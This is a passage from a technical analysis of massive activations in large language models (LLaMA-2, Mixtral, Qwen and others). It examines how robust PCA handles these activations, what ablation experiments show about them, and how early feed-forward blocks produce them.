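The block test can give the wrong answer because it ignores the rest of the matrix. With 1,024 tokens and 4,096 channels again, let L be a matrix of ones, and let S subtract 1 from every entry of one channel. Counted alone, the column of −1s contributes 32 to the PCP objective in L and 16 in S, so the test assigns it to S. But M is a matrix of ones with one column of zeros. Putting all of M in L gives an objective of about 2,047.7, while the true pair gives 2,048 + 16 = 2,064. PCP therefore returns S = 0 and misses the column. To be sure about a block in a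 real activation matrix, one has to run PCP on the whole matrix or find a Q that passes both checks for it.

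## Four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B

LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 channels, usually has exactly four massive activations per text. Sun, Chen and colleagues fed it short sentences of roughly ten tokens and plotted all of the about 40,000 entries in each activation matrix at a middle layer. The massive activations were in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or newline. A text with neither a full stop nor a newline had only two, both on the first token.

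The pattern was the same in 100 longer sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, a public text collection. The large values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, where a feed-forward block writes them into the residual stream. They stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The table gives the largest magnitudes in one activation matrix from each of three models.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 100th | Median |
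|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 45.7 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 182.8 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

LLaMA-2-13B is the simplest case, with two massive activations, in channels 2100 and 4743, that always occur on the first token, whatever word it is. Mixtral-8x7B also uses two channels, 2070 and 3398, but the affected tokens include delimiters and words such as "and" and "of", mostly early in the text. Its largest magnitudes fall off gradually, and the fifth largest is still about 1,000 times the median, so the number of massive activations depends on the threshold chosen.

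The values hardly vary between texts. Over the 100 long sequences, the largest value in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, compared with about 1% in LLaMA-2-13B. By comparison, the entry of median size in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

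In some models, the positions of massive activations depend on whether the text starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token. Many tokenizers can add this token, but Sun, Chen and colleagues normally left it off. When they added it, the positions stayed the same in both LLaMA-2 models, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the special token. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, saw a similar shift in Mistral-7B. In their example, the massive activations were on the first full stop and disappeared from there when the special token was added.

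### The 2 × 2 block

Two tokens and two channels make a 2 × 2 block. The published tables don't specify which token holds which of the four values, but other measurements narrow it down. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the rows of different spike tokens in LLaMA-2-7B have a cosine similarity close to 1 once the spikes have appeared, which means that they point in almost the same direction. Only two arrangements of the four magnitudes give a cosine above 0.96. In one of them, the two largest values share a token, and in the other they share a channel. If they shared a channel, they would have the same sign, because the rows are parallel. On average they have opposite signs, so they must share a token. Up to the order of the rows and columns, the block is then

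$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2622&-1547\\802&-477.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is an inference from several sets of texts. It doesn't show whether the first token or the full stop has the larger pair, but the singular values are the same either way.

The calculations from here on start from the published magnitudes, but Sun, Chen and colleagues did not carry them out. The ratio between the two channels is 1.695 in the first row and 1.680 in the second, so B is very close to rank one. Its singular values follow from the sum of squares and the determinant:

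$$\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2=10{,}139{,}112,\qquad \sigma_1\sigma_2=|\det B|\approx10{,}787,$$

which gives $\sigma_1\approx3{,}184.2$ and $\sigma_2\approx3.4$. The first component accounts for all but about a millionth of the block's squared entries. It gives the two tokens weights of 0.956 and 0.293 and the two channels weights of 0.861 and −0.508.

So if S consists of these four entries, it is almost a rank-one matrix. Like a matrix with a single nonzero entry, it could therefore also serve as L, but L would then be very spiky, with a parameter μ of about 28,000 in a ten-token text and 11 million in a text of 4,096 tokens.

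### PCP and truncated SVD disagree

For ten tokens and 4,096 channels, the standard weight is λ = 1/64. Storing the block in S or in L adds these amounts to the PCP objective:

$$\text{in }S:\ \frac{2622+1547+802+477.3}{64}\approx85,\qquad\text{in }L:\ 3184.2+3.4\approx3188.$$

S is about 37 times cheaper, so the whole block, taken alone, goes to S, as the block test also predicts.

On a text of only ten tokens, PCP could put much of the ordinary data in S along with the spikes, so S wouldn't necessarily have only four nonzero entries. Under the standard weight, an ordinary token that points in its own direction adds no more to PCP's objective in S than in L, as is true of any single row. A useful split requires many more tokens, so that the directions they share add less to the objective in L than in S.

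Truncated SVD, by contrast, makes the block its first component. The magnitudes in the table and the published cut-offs for the top 1% and top 10% of entries (1.1 and 0.6) put bounds on the other entries. In a ten-token matrix, the squares of those entries sum to between about 47,500 and about 357,000, compared with 10.1 million for the block. The block therefore has between 96.6% and 99.5% of the matrix's total squared size, so the uncentred top-component share $p_1$ is at least 0.966, whatever the other eight tokens were.

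The four massive activations make up a smaller share of the sum of squared activations in longer texts, because they stay the same size while more ordinary tokens add to the total. In a text of 4,096 tokens, they still account for more than half of the sum if the other entries have a root-mean-square size below about 0.78.

RMSNorm makes the two spike tokens almost identical. It gives every row a length of 64, so if we ignore the rest of each row and the learned gain, their values in the two channels are about (55.1, −32.5) and (55.0, −32.7). Sun, Chen and colleagues also described the normalised rows as "extremely similar". In a text of T tokens, the two rows together contribute 2/T of the sum of squared entries, which is 20% for ten tokens and 0.05% for 4,096. Decomposing the matrix after RMSNorm therefore makes the problem much smaller in a long text.

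### The guarantees on a 4,096-token text

Suppose now that the text has 4,096 tokens, of which two are spike tokens, and that everything except the block is exactly low-rank. S has at most two nonzero entries in any row or column. The deterministic condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, as Candès and colleagues restate it, becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{4096}}<\frac1{12},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu r<7.1.$$

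The rank of L can therefore be at most 7, even if L is perfectly spread out. In that ideal case, the conditions of Hsu and colleagues still allow a rank of 100.

Outlier pursuit treats the two spike tokens as outliers, with γ = 2/4,096. The condition of Xu and colleagues is then

$$\frac{2}{4094}\le\frac{9/121}{\mu r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu r\le152.$$

Their smaller constant for noisy data gives a limit of about 18. These limits are not directly comparable with 7.1, because outlier pursuit does not depend on how L is spread over the channels. This is an advantage here, since the outlier features of LLaMA-2-7B may concentrate L in a few channels.

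The massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B violate the assumption of random positions in the theorem of Candès and colleagues. Four random positions in a matrix of this size would form a 2 × 2 block with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, but the model produces such a block in nearly every text.

For exactly four entries, though, a counting argument makes the false assumption harmless. There are about $3.3\times10^{27}$ ways to place four entries in the matrix, all equally likely under the assumption. If PCP failed for even one of them, its failure probability would be at least $3\times10^{-28}$. But the theorem limits that probability to $c\cdot4096^{-10}$, or about $7.5\times10^{-37}c$. PCP therefore succeeds for every placement, including this one, unless the unspecified constant c exceeds about 400 million. The theorem's limit on the rank of L, which contains another unspecified constant,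 still applies. With six or more entries, there are too many placements for the argument to work.

| Result | Limit for two spike tokens in 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues, with the counting argument | μr at most about 59ρᵣ, with ρᵣ unspecified |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | μr below 7.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, exact data | μr at most 152 |
| Xu and colleagues, noisy data | μr at most 18 |

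The deterministic limit is stricter for models with more spike tokens. With k spike tokens per text, it requires μr < 28.4/k². No L can meet this condition with six spike tokens, a plausible number for Mixtral. Outlier pursuit would still allow μr up to about 50.

### Stacking 100 sequences

Researchers often pool many texts before computing principal components. If we stack 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the matrix has 409,600 rows and S has 400 nonzero entries, 200 in each of the two spike channels. The deterministic condition then requires μr below 0.07, which is impossible, and the counting argument no longer applies either. The outlier pursuit limit on μr is still 152, because the fraction of spike tokens is the same.

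The 200 spike rows are nearly parallel, so they still form an almost rank-one matrix, with a largest singular value of about 31,800. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the newer Qwen3-4B, where the spike token's row kept almost the same direction across inputs and later layers. A direction that recurs in every text looks more like structure than a single odd entry does, so one might expect PCP to move the spikes to L once the stack is tall enough.

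With the standard weight, the spikes never add less to the objective in L than in S. For 100 sequences λ falls to 1/640, and the spikes add about 851 in S and 31,800 in L, so the ratio is still 37. Each additional sequence lengthens the matrix in the same proportion as it adds spikes, and the lower λ exactly offsets the extra spikes' effect on the ratio. If λ were kept at 1/64, the spikes would add less in L than in S after about 1,400 sequences, even though the model and the kind of text were unchanged.

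### Below the top four

The fifth-largest value in the LLaMA-2-7B matrix is 156.9, which is above 100 in magnitude but only about 785 times the median, so it misses a strict threshold of 1,000 times the median. The tenth-largest is 45.7, or about 230 times the median. A sparse part with exactly four entries would exclude these values.

The values after the four largest are big enough to affect a least-squares fit. Once the block is removed, the fifth value alone would account for between 7% and 52% of the remaining sum of squares, so a truncated SVD of the remainder might just find the next spike. Nothing in PCP limits S to four entries, and it may well put some of these values there. If the ten largest entries all fell on the two spike tokens, five on each, the deterministic limit on μr would drop from 7.1 to 1.1.

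The four-entry S is an idealisation, because the magnitudes in LLaMA-2-7B drop by only a factor of three after the fourth entry. A sharp cutoff describes LLaMA-2-13B better, where the magnitudes fall from 781 to 51 after the second entry, a factor of 15.

### Zeroing the entries and averaging them

In many applications of robust PCA, S contains errors that one wants to remove. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the massive activations are errors of this kind. They changed the values of these activations once, in the layer where the activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They then measured the model's perplexity on three text collections and its average accuracy on five sets of questions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

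| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Setting four activations out of millions to zero reduced LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on five question sets to slightly below chance. Chance is about 40%, because three of the sets offer two possible answers and the other two mostly offer four. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

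Replacing the values with their averages over 100 sequences did almost no harm. The model depends on the large values but doesn't seem to use how they vary between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that a model adds regardless of its input. They suggest that the first token is a convenient place to store a constant because every later token can attend to it, and that a full stop is convenient because it has little meaning to overwrite. In CLIP ViT-L, an image model, they also found that setting the values to zero did much more harm than averaging them.

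To study the other tokens, an analyst may set aside the S that PCP would find in LLaMA-2-7B. But anyone who compresses the activations and then runs the model on the result has to add S back rather than discard it as corruption.

RMSNorm partly explains both results. The two large values in a row vary by about the same percentage, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the ratio between the spike channels is almost fixed. If both values rise by 5%, the length of the row also rises by about 5%, and normalisation cancels the change. In the row with the larger pair, RMSNorm normally multiplies all the other entries by about 0.02. Zeroing the large values removes the constant, but it also means that later layers receive these other entries at a much larger scale, which may cause some of the damage.

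A value can also vary too little to matter to the model but still enough to affect PCA. Subtracting the average values from each text leaves typical errors of 141 and 83, still about 700 and 400 times the median. Removing the entries themselves is safer for a spectral analysis.

Oh and colleagues reached a similar result by changing weights instead of activations. In Llama-3-8B, they zeroed the rows of two weight matrices that produce the five largest values inside the relevant feed-forward block, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Average perplexity rose from 8.22 to 122.74, and in Llama-3.1-405B it rose from 3.61 to 1,134.77.

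### Many other models do not need them

The two LLaMA-2 models are a poor guide to other families. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) examined 18 models and found massive activations in all but OLMo-2-7B. They repeated the zeroing and averaging on the other 17, this time with the beginning-of-sequence token in place.

| WikiText perplexity after zeroing | Models |
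|---|---|
| More than 600 times higher | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B |
| About 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Less than 12% different | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-2-11B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-12B |

LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity again rose sharply, from 5.13 to about 8,977, but nearly half the models barely changed. Phi-4 went from 6.08 to 6.23, and Gemma-3-12B from 5.49 to 5.52. The choice of text matters a little, since Gemma-3-1B got only 4% worse on WikiText but 27% worse on PG-19, a collection of books. Setting the values to their means left WikiText perplexity nearly unchanged in all 17 models. The values are therefore nearly constant even in models that barely need them, so the averaging test alone can't show that a model relies on them.

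Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. In the vulnerable ones, the largest activations tend to rise suddenly in the early layers, stay flat through the middle and fall suddenly at the end, as they do in LLaMA-2-7B. Gemma-7B is an exception, since it is among the most vulnerable but its largest activations appear in the last layer. Model size isn't a reliable predictor either. In the Gemma-3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model degraded badly, while the 1-billion and 12-billion models did not.

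They also found exceptions to the usual locations in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, where some massive activations occurred on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which are neither delimiters nor function words. In several Gemma models, the values kept growing from layer to layer. Across models, massive activations were still few in number and limited to a few fixed channels.

Two other papers disagree more directly with the LLaMA-2 results. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the massive activations that residual connections carry has no measurable effect on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse of LLaMA-2-7B, which two groups have observed, but it would fit the eight models in the last row of the table.

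*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that even replacing spikes with averages can do harm. In a hybrid model with 340 million parameters, replacing four spike coordinates with channel means gave a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 14.6 for deleting four random coordinates. But those means came only from the text before each test passage, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the massive values themselves over many texts. If a channel's mean includes its ordinary tokens, it will be far below the spike, and the replacement will be closer to zeroing.

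PCP cannot distinguish models that need their massive activations from models that don't, because it assigns a block of four large values to the sparse component S in both cases. Finding out whether a model needs them requires intervening on the model.

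## How a feed-forward block writes the spikes

The four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B form a matrix of almost exactly rank one and recur at nearly the same values in every text. Both facts follow from how one early feed-forward block computes its output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out this computation for Llama and Qwen models. Three other papers trace the cause to a few rows of weights, a single layer and a single channel, and their findings overlap more than a reader would expect from their titles.

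### Step-up and step-down blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward. They compared the three largest channel magnitudes in the residual stream with what each block had just added. The tokens that will spike look ordinary at first. Then one or two "step-up" blocks add extreme values to the spike channels, and near the end a few "step-down" blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign.

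| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Oh and colleagues found the same origin for all three Llama models with a different method. They place it in layer 2 of LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, where the feed-forward block is block 4, and in layer 4 of LLaMA-2-13B, where it is block 8.

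All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks, but several of the step-down blocks are attention blocks, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block cancels the spikes by itself. Feed-forward blocks therefore explain how the spikes arise better than they explain how the spikes disappear.

In between, the residual stream carries the spikes, and the middle blocks typically add values to the spike channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes, or about 3 to 26 for a spike of 2,600. Decomposing what a middle block adds, instead of the residual stream, therefore avoids most of the problem.

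*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the residual connections to test whether they carry massive activations to later layers. Massive activations still appeared in early layers but largely stopped spreading. The same paper found that values in ResNet18, an image network, grew gradually from layer to layer, so the onset isn't always sudden.

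*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Over 100 prompts, the ratio of outlier activations to the mean averaged 41 in layer 2, 52 in layer 3 and 50 in layer 21, compared with 5 to 10 in most layers. The two early peaks and the late one would fit a step-up and a step-down, but the ratios don't show whether the late values have the opposite sign.

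The cancellation may also explain why massive activations appear on the first token again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* observes but does not explain. A step-down block has to write values as large as the ones it cancels, and in the related Qwen3-8B the step-down blocks are in the last two layers.

### The output grows with the square of the alignment

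Let h be the normalised row of one token as it enters a step-up block, with the learned gain absorbed into the weights. The block first computes an intermediate vector, whose entries researchers call neurons. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ for neuron i, and let $w_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects neuron i to output channel k. In LLaMA-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changes its input for spike tokens, so SiLU(x) ≈ x. Output channel k is then

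$$y_k\approx\sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h)=h^\top U_k h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,g_iu_i^\top.$$

Swapping $U_k$ for its transpose gives the same number, so we can replace it with the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_{kj}$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_{kj}$, which gives

$$y_k\approx h^\top S_k h=\sum_j\lambda_{kj}\,(s_{kj}^\top h)^2.$$

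For most channels no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike channels of LLaMA-2-7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector s is nearly the same in all of them. We can therefore drop the other terms. RMSNorm gives h the length √d, so $s^\top h=\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where θ is the angle between h and s, and

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

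The last line of the published derivation has $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it because the square is missing. With d = 4,096 and perfect alignment, the published expression is too small by a factor of 64. It also changes sign when h points away from s, which a squared term cannot do.

The corrected formula shows how the same weights can give a few tokens outputs thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. For a row in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned row gets $4{,}096\lambda_k$, and even a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\lambda_k$. In LLaMA-2-7B, the spikes on one token are about 3.3 times as large as those on the other, but by the formula its cosine would be only 1.8 times as large.

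The weights themselves explain the shared eigenvector. In spike channels, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries $w_{ki}$ for certain neurons, and for these neurons $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. Suppose one neuron dominates and $u_i=c\,g_i$. Then

$$S_k\approx c\,w_{ki}\,g_ig_i^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one. Its eigenvector lies along $g_i$ for every channel, and its eigenvalue depends on the channel only through $w_{ki}$. The ratios between spikes in different channels therefore equal the ratios between the corresponding entries in one column of $W_{\text{down}}$.

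### The spikes as an outer product

Write $a_t=d\cos^2\theta_t$ for token t. The step-up block adds approximately

$$Y_{tk}\approx a_t\lambda_k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y\approx a\lambda^\top$$

to the spike channels, and this matrix has rank one however many tokens spike. Few tokens have a large $a_t$ and few channels have a large $\lambda_k$, so the massive entries fill a small rectangle where those rows and columns cross. Since $a_t$ can't be negative, all the spikes in a channel have the same sign, which agrees with the arrangement inferred for LLaMA-2-7B.

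If several neurons contribute, the rank can be as high as the number that do, but it stays close to one if their columns in $W_{\text{down}}$ are nearly parallel.

The positions of the spikes are thus far from random. A token that triggers one spike channel also triggers the others in fixed proportion. PCP makes no use of this pattern, since it adds up the absolute entries of S one by one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify three spike channels in Llama-3-8B (788, 1384 and 4062). With three channels and a text of up to 4,096 tokens, PCP would need at least 1,366 spike tokens before it could put the whole block, taken alone, in L. PCP assigns the spikes to S because few tokens have them, even though a single factor $a_t$ multiplying a fixed pattern is the kind of structure that L is supposed to hold.

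### Why the first token and the full stop

Most tokens don't spike, because their rows are not aligned with s. The first token's row almost always is, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues offer a simple explanation. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block acts on it as a linear map that is the same in every text. In early layers, these maps turn its row towards s.

When every vocabulary item was tested in first position, over 98% became spike tokens in each of the seven models, including 31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA-2-7B. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions. Most of the items that did not spike in first position were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values, probably because the training data seldom contained them.

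Full stops and newlines acquire spikes in a slightly different way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned gain, so their vectors are unusually long after normalisation. In many early attention heads, these delimiters then attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

This explanation covers the seven Llama and Qwen models. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, Oh and colleagues saw massive activations on the first token only when it was the beginning-of-sequence token.

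### Before and after RMSNorm

The fixed ratios also explain why RMSNorm makes the two spike rows of LLaMA-2-7B almost identical. Before the step-up block, these rows still point in different directions.

A made-up example with 1,024 tokens and 4,096 channels shows what this does to a decomposition. It has one spike of 3,000 and ordinary entries of typical size 0.5, and it leaves out the learned gain.

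| | Raw matrix | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the spike row | 3,000 | 64 |
| Length of every other row | 32 | 64 |
| Spike row's share of the sum of squares | 90% | 0.1% |
| Typical ordinary entry in the spike row | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Typical entry in the other rows | 0.5 | 1 |

The first component of a truncated SVD is the spike when the matrix is raw, but probably a direction that many ordinary tokens share when the matrix is normalised. PCP is less sensitive to normalisation because it assigns a lone entry to S whatever its size.

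In the raw matrix, the spike token's other entries are of normal size, and PCP may recover them in L once the spike is in S. After RMSNorm, these entries are about 100 times smaller than those of other tokens. The raw matrix is therefore better for studying what else the spike token carries, while the normalised matrix is better for studying what the next block receives.

Normalisation helps less with short texts. If every ten-token sentence contains two spike tokens, the spike rows make up 20% of the sum of squares no matter how many sentences are stacked. That share could be enough to make the spike pattern the first component.

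After the learned gain is applied, the rows no longer have equal lengths. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* compares the first token with the others at the RMSNorm before each feed-forward block. Their rows have similar lengths until layer 7, where the first token's row becomes much longer. Only the gain can cause this difference, and the first token's squared entries are concentrated in the channels with large gains. A matrix taken after the gain can contain one much longer row even before the massive activations exist.

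The same paper also tests which entries of the normalised row later blocks depend on. Zeroing the first token's largest channels before attention reduced a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is about chance because each question has two choices. Zeroing the channels with the largest gains instead gave an accuracy of 81.0%. The large entries of a spike row can therefore matter a great deal even after RMSNorm has reduced them to an ordinary size.

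### Massive weights, a single layer and a gating channel

Oh and colleagues (2024) searched the weights for the cause of the spikes. They fed each model its beginning-of-sequence token and found that extreme values appear in the intermediate vector of one early feed-forward block before they reach the residual stream. They use the term "top-k massive weights" for the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce the k largest values in that vector.

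Zeroing the top five rows badly damages Llama models. The opposite test keeps these five rows and zeroes all the others in the same two matrices, several thousand times as many weights. Average accuracy on five question sets then fell only from 73.0% to 71.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 81.3% to 76.4% in Llama-3.1-405B, but Llama-3-70B dropped from 80.1% to 59.4%. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row was nearly enough to preserve accuracy. This feed-forward block therefore seems to serve mainly to write the spikes, at least in the smaller Llama models.

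Gemma-2 was an exception, since completely zeroing both matrices caused no noticeable loss. The model normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, which may explain the difference.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer and attributes them to both the feed-forward block and the RMSNorm before it. The evidence comes mainly from Qwen3-4B, where the layer was the same for inputs of about ten tokens and inputs of more than 1,000. The massive activations were much smaller without that RMSNorm. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers but faded in later layers.

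Neither ablation quite isolates a cause. Removing RMSNorm removes the learned gain but also changes the length of h, and the output depends on the square of that length. Halving the length would make the spikes a quarter as large even if the gain had played no part. If large values still appear without the feed-forward block, other parts of the model must be able to produce them too. The table of step-up blocks also lists two such blocks for Qwen2.5-7B.

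In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the cause to one channel of the feed-forward block's input. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B five random tokens at a time. In one example, the first token's value was 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The later tokens' values in channel 894 were between −0.8 and 1.0.

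One experiment tested whether a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations. The block received random vectors whose largest entry had been swapped into that channel, and its output had massive activations. Swapping the largest entry into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not produce them. The input also has to be fairly extreme, since vectors with less extreme entries gave a peak of only about 40.

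They also derived what happens as the value x in the gating channel, numbered i, grows. Let $\omega_j$ be column j of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length 1. Then

$$y\approx x^2\sum_j\alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the product of neuron j's gate weight for channel i, its up weight for channel i and the original length of its column. If the gate weight is negative, $\alpha_j$ is zero, because SiLU shuts off that neuron. For channel 894, a single neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and its column has the same shape as the massive activations. In the other five models, two or three neurons matter.

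| Work | Where it puts the cause | Models | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | A few rows of the gate and up matrices | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-3, Gemma-2 | Zeroing these rows, or all the others |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | A trigger direction shared by the spike channels | Seven Llama and Qwen models | Training new models with other feed-forward blocks |
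| *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* | RMSNorm and the feed-forward block of one layer | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Removing either one |
| Mao and colleagues | One channel of the feed-forward input | Six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Overwriting the channel |

### One computation at several points

For LLaMA-2-7B, these accounts are consistent in detail and mostly describe different steps of the same process. Mao and colleagues found that the model's gating channel is 310 and that it acts mainly through neurons 10411 and 7890. Oh and colleagues had listed the same two neurons as the largest, ranking them by size on the beginning-of-sequence token without using the gating channel. A large value in channel 310 therefore excites these two neurons, whose columns in $W_{\text{down}}$ write to the spike channels. The two papers also agree on neurons 2427 and 198 for Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek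 model derived from the Llama 3 family.

Their main disagreement is about SiLU. Mao and colleagues tested on six models whether SiLU leaves the first token's gate inputs nearly unchanged. If it did, the cosine similarity between output and input and the ratio of output length to input length would both be close to 1. LLaMA-2-7B comes closest, with 0.97 and 0.81. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 0.23 and 0.16, and QwQ-32B has 0.30 and 0.12, so the approximation SiLU(x) ≈ x clearly fails for those two models when applied to all neurons.

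A weaker form of the quadratic formula can still hold despite this objection. Neurons with large negative gate inputs contribute almost nothing, so we can leave them out of $U_k$. The spikes need only a few neurons with large positive inputs, even if SiLU shuts off most of the others. Mao and colleagues derive a quadratic formula of this kind as a limit. But the trigger then depends on the sign of h, whereas $h^\top S_kh$ is the same for h and −h.

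Mao and colleagues confirmed this asymmetry in LLaMA-3.2-1B by overwriting channel 894 of the first token in ten sentences. When they set the channel to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46.

The same experiment also suggests that this channel doesn't trigger the spikes alone. Setting it to 0 or even −2.5 left the first token's share of attention near 0.89, although ordinary tokens have similar values in that channel and don't spike. Mao and colleagues say that the massive activations remained as well, but they show outputs only for 25 and −25, so the size of the spikes near zero is unclear. If the spikes do remain, other channels of the first token must help trigger them. A trigger direction spread over several channels would explain that better than a single gate.

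For robust PCA, the most useful result is that the spike pattern can be computed from the weights alone. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the sine of the angle between the calculated limit and the dominant column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is only 0.0055. An analyst could project this direction out of every row and leave the rest of the spike token's entries in place, without using PCP to find the spikes. The direction must be accurate, because an error of 0.5% in a row of length 3,000 would leave a residue of length 15, about half the length of an ordinary row in the example above.

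The pattern may be harder to calculate in other architectures. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained new 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward blocks on 100 billion tokens each. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard gated block and 3,369 with an older design that uses the GeLU function. The GeLU design has no second factor to multiply by, so its output grows only linearly for large inputs, and spikes evidently don't require quadratic growth. The largest activation still reached 688 with purely linear feed-forward blocks and 637 with extra attention blocks instead of feed-forward ones. In these last two designs the spikes built up over several layers, so no single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ has to fix their ratios.

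## The first token and the apparent loss of rank in middle layers

When a feed-forward block writes spikes into one token, that token's row in the activation matrix gets a much larger norm than the others, which changes every measure based on singular values. Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy dips halfway through many models, a pattern called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later traced the valley to the first token's row.

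### Entropy falls where the first token's norm jumps

They ran six models (Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom 1.7B) on the roughly 7,500 school maths problems in the GSM8K training set. At every layer they recorded the entropy, the norm of the beginning-of-sequence token's row, and the sink rate, the share of attention heads with a sink at that token under the 0.3 rule. When the norm jumped, usually somewhere in the first six layers, the entropy fell and the sink rate rose.

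They checked the timing by correlating changes from one layer to the next. The change in norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy at the same layer (standard deviation 0.18 across models) and 0.58 with the change in sink rate one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). LLaMA-3-8B pulls both averages towards zero because its first token has a very large norm in almost every layer, so little changes between layers. Most layers change little in the other models too, so each correlation probably depends on the few layers where the norm jumps or falls.

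The pattern looked very similar on code, web prose and harder maths problems, and it starts at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although only on a single prompt. In the two Pythia models, all three changes appeared together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

### One long row forces a dominant singular value

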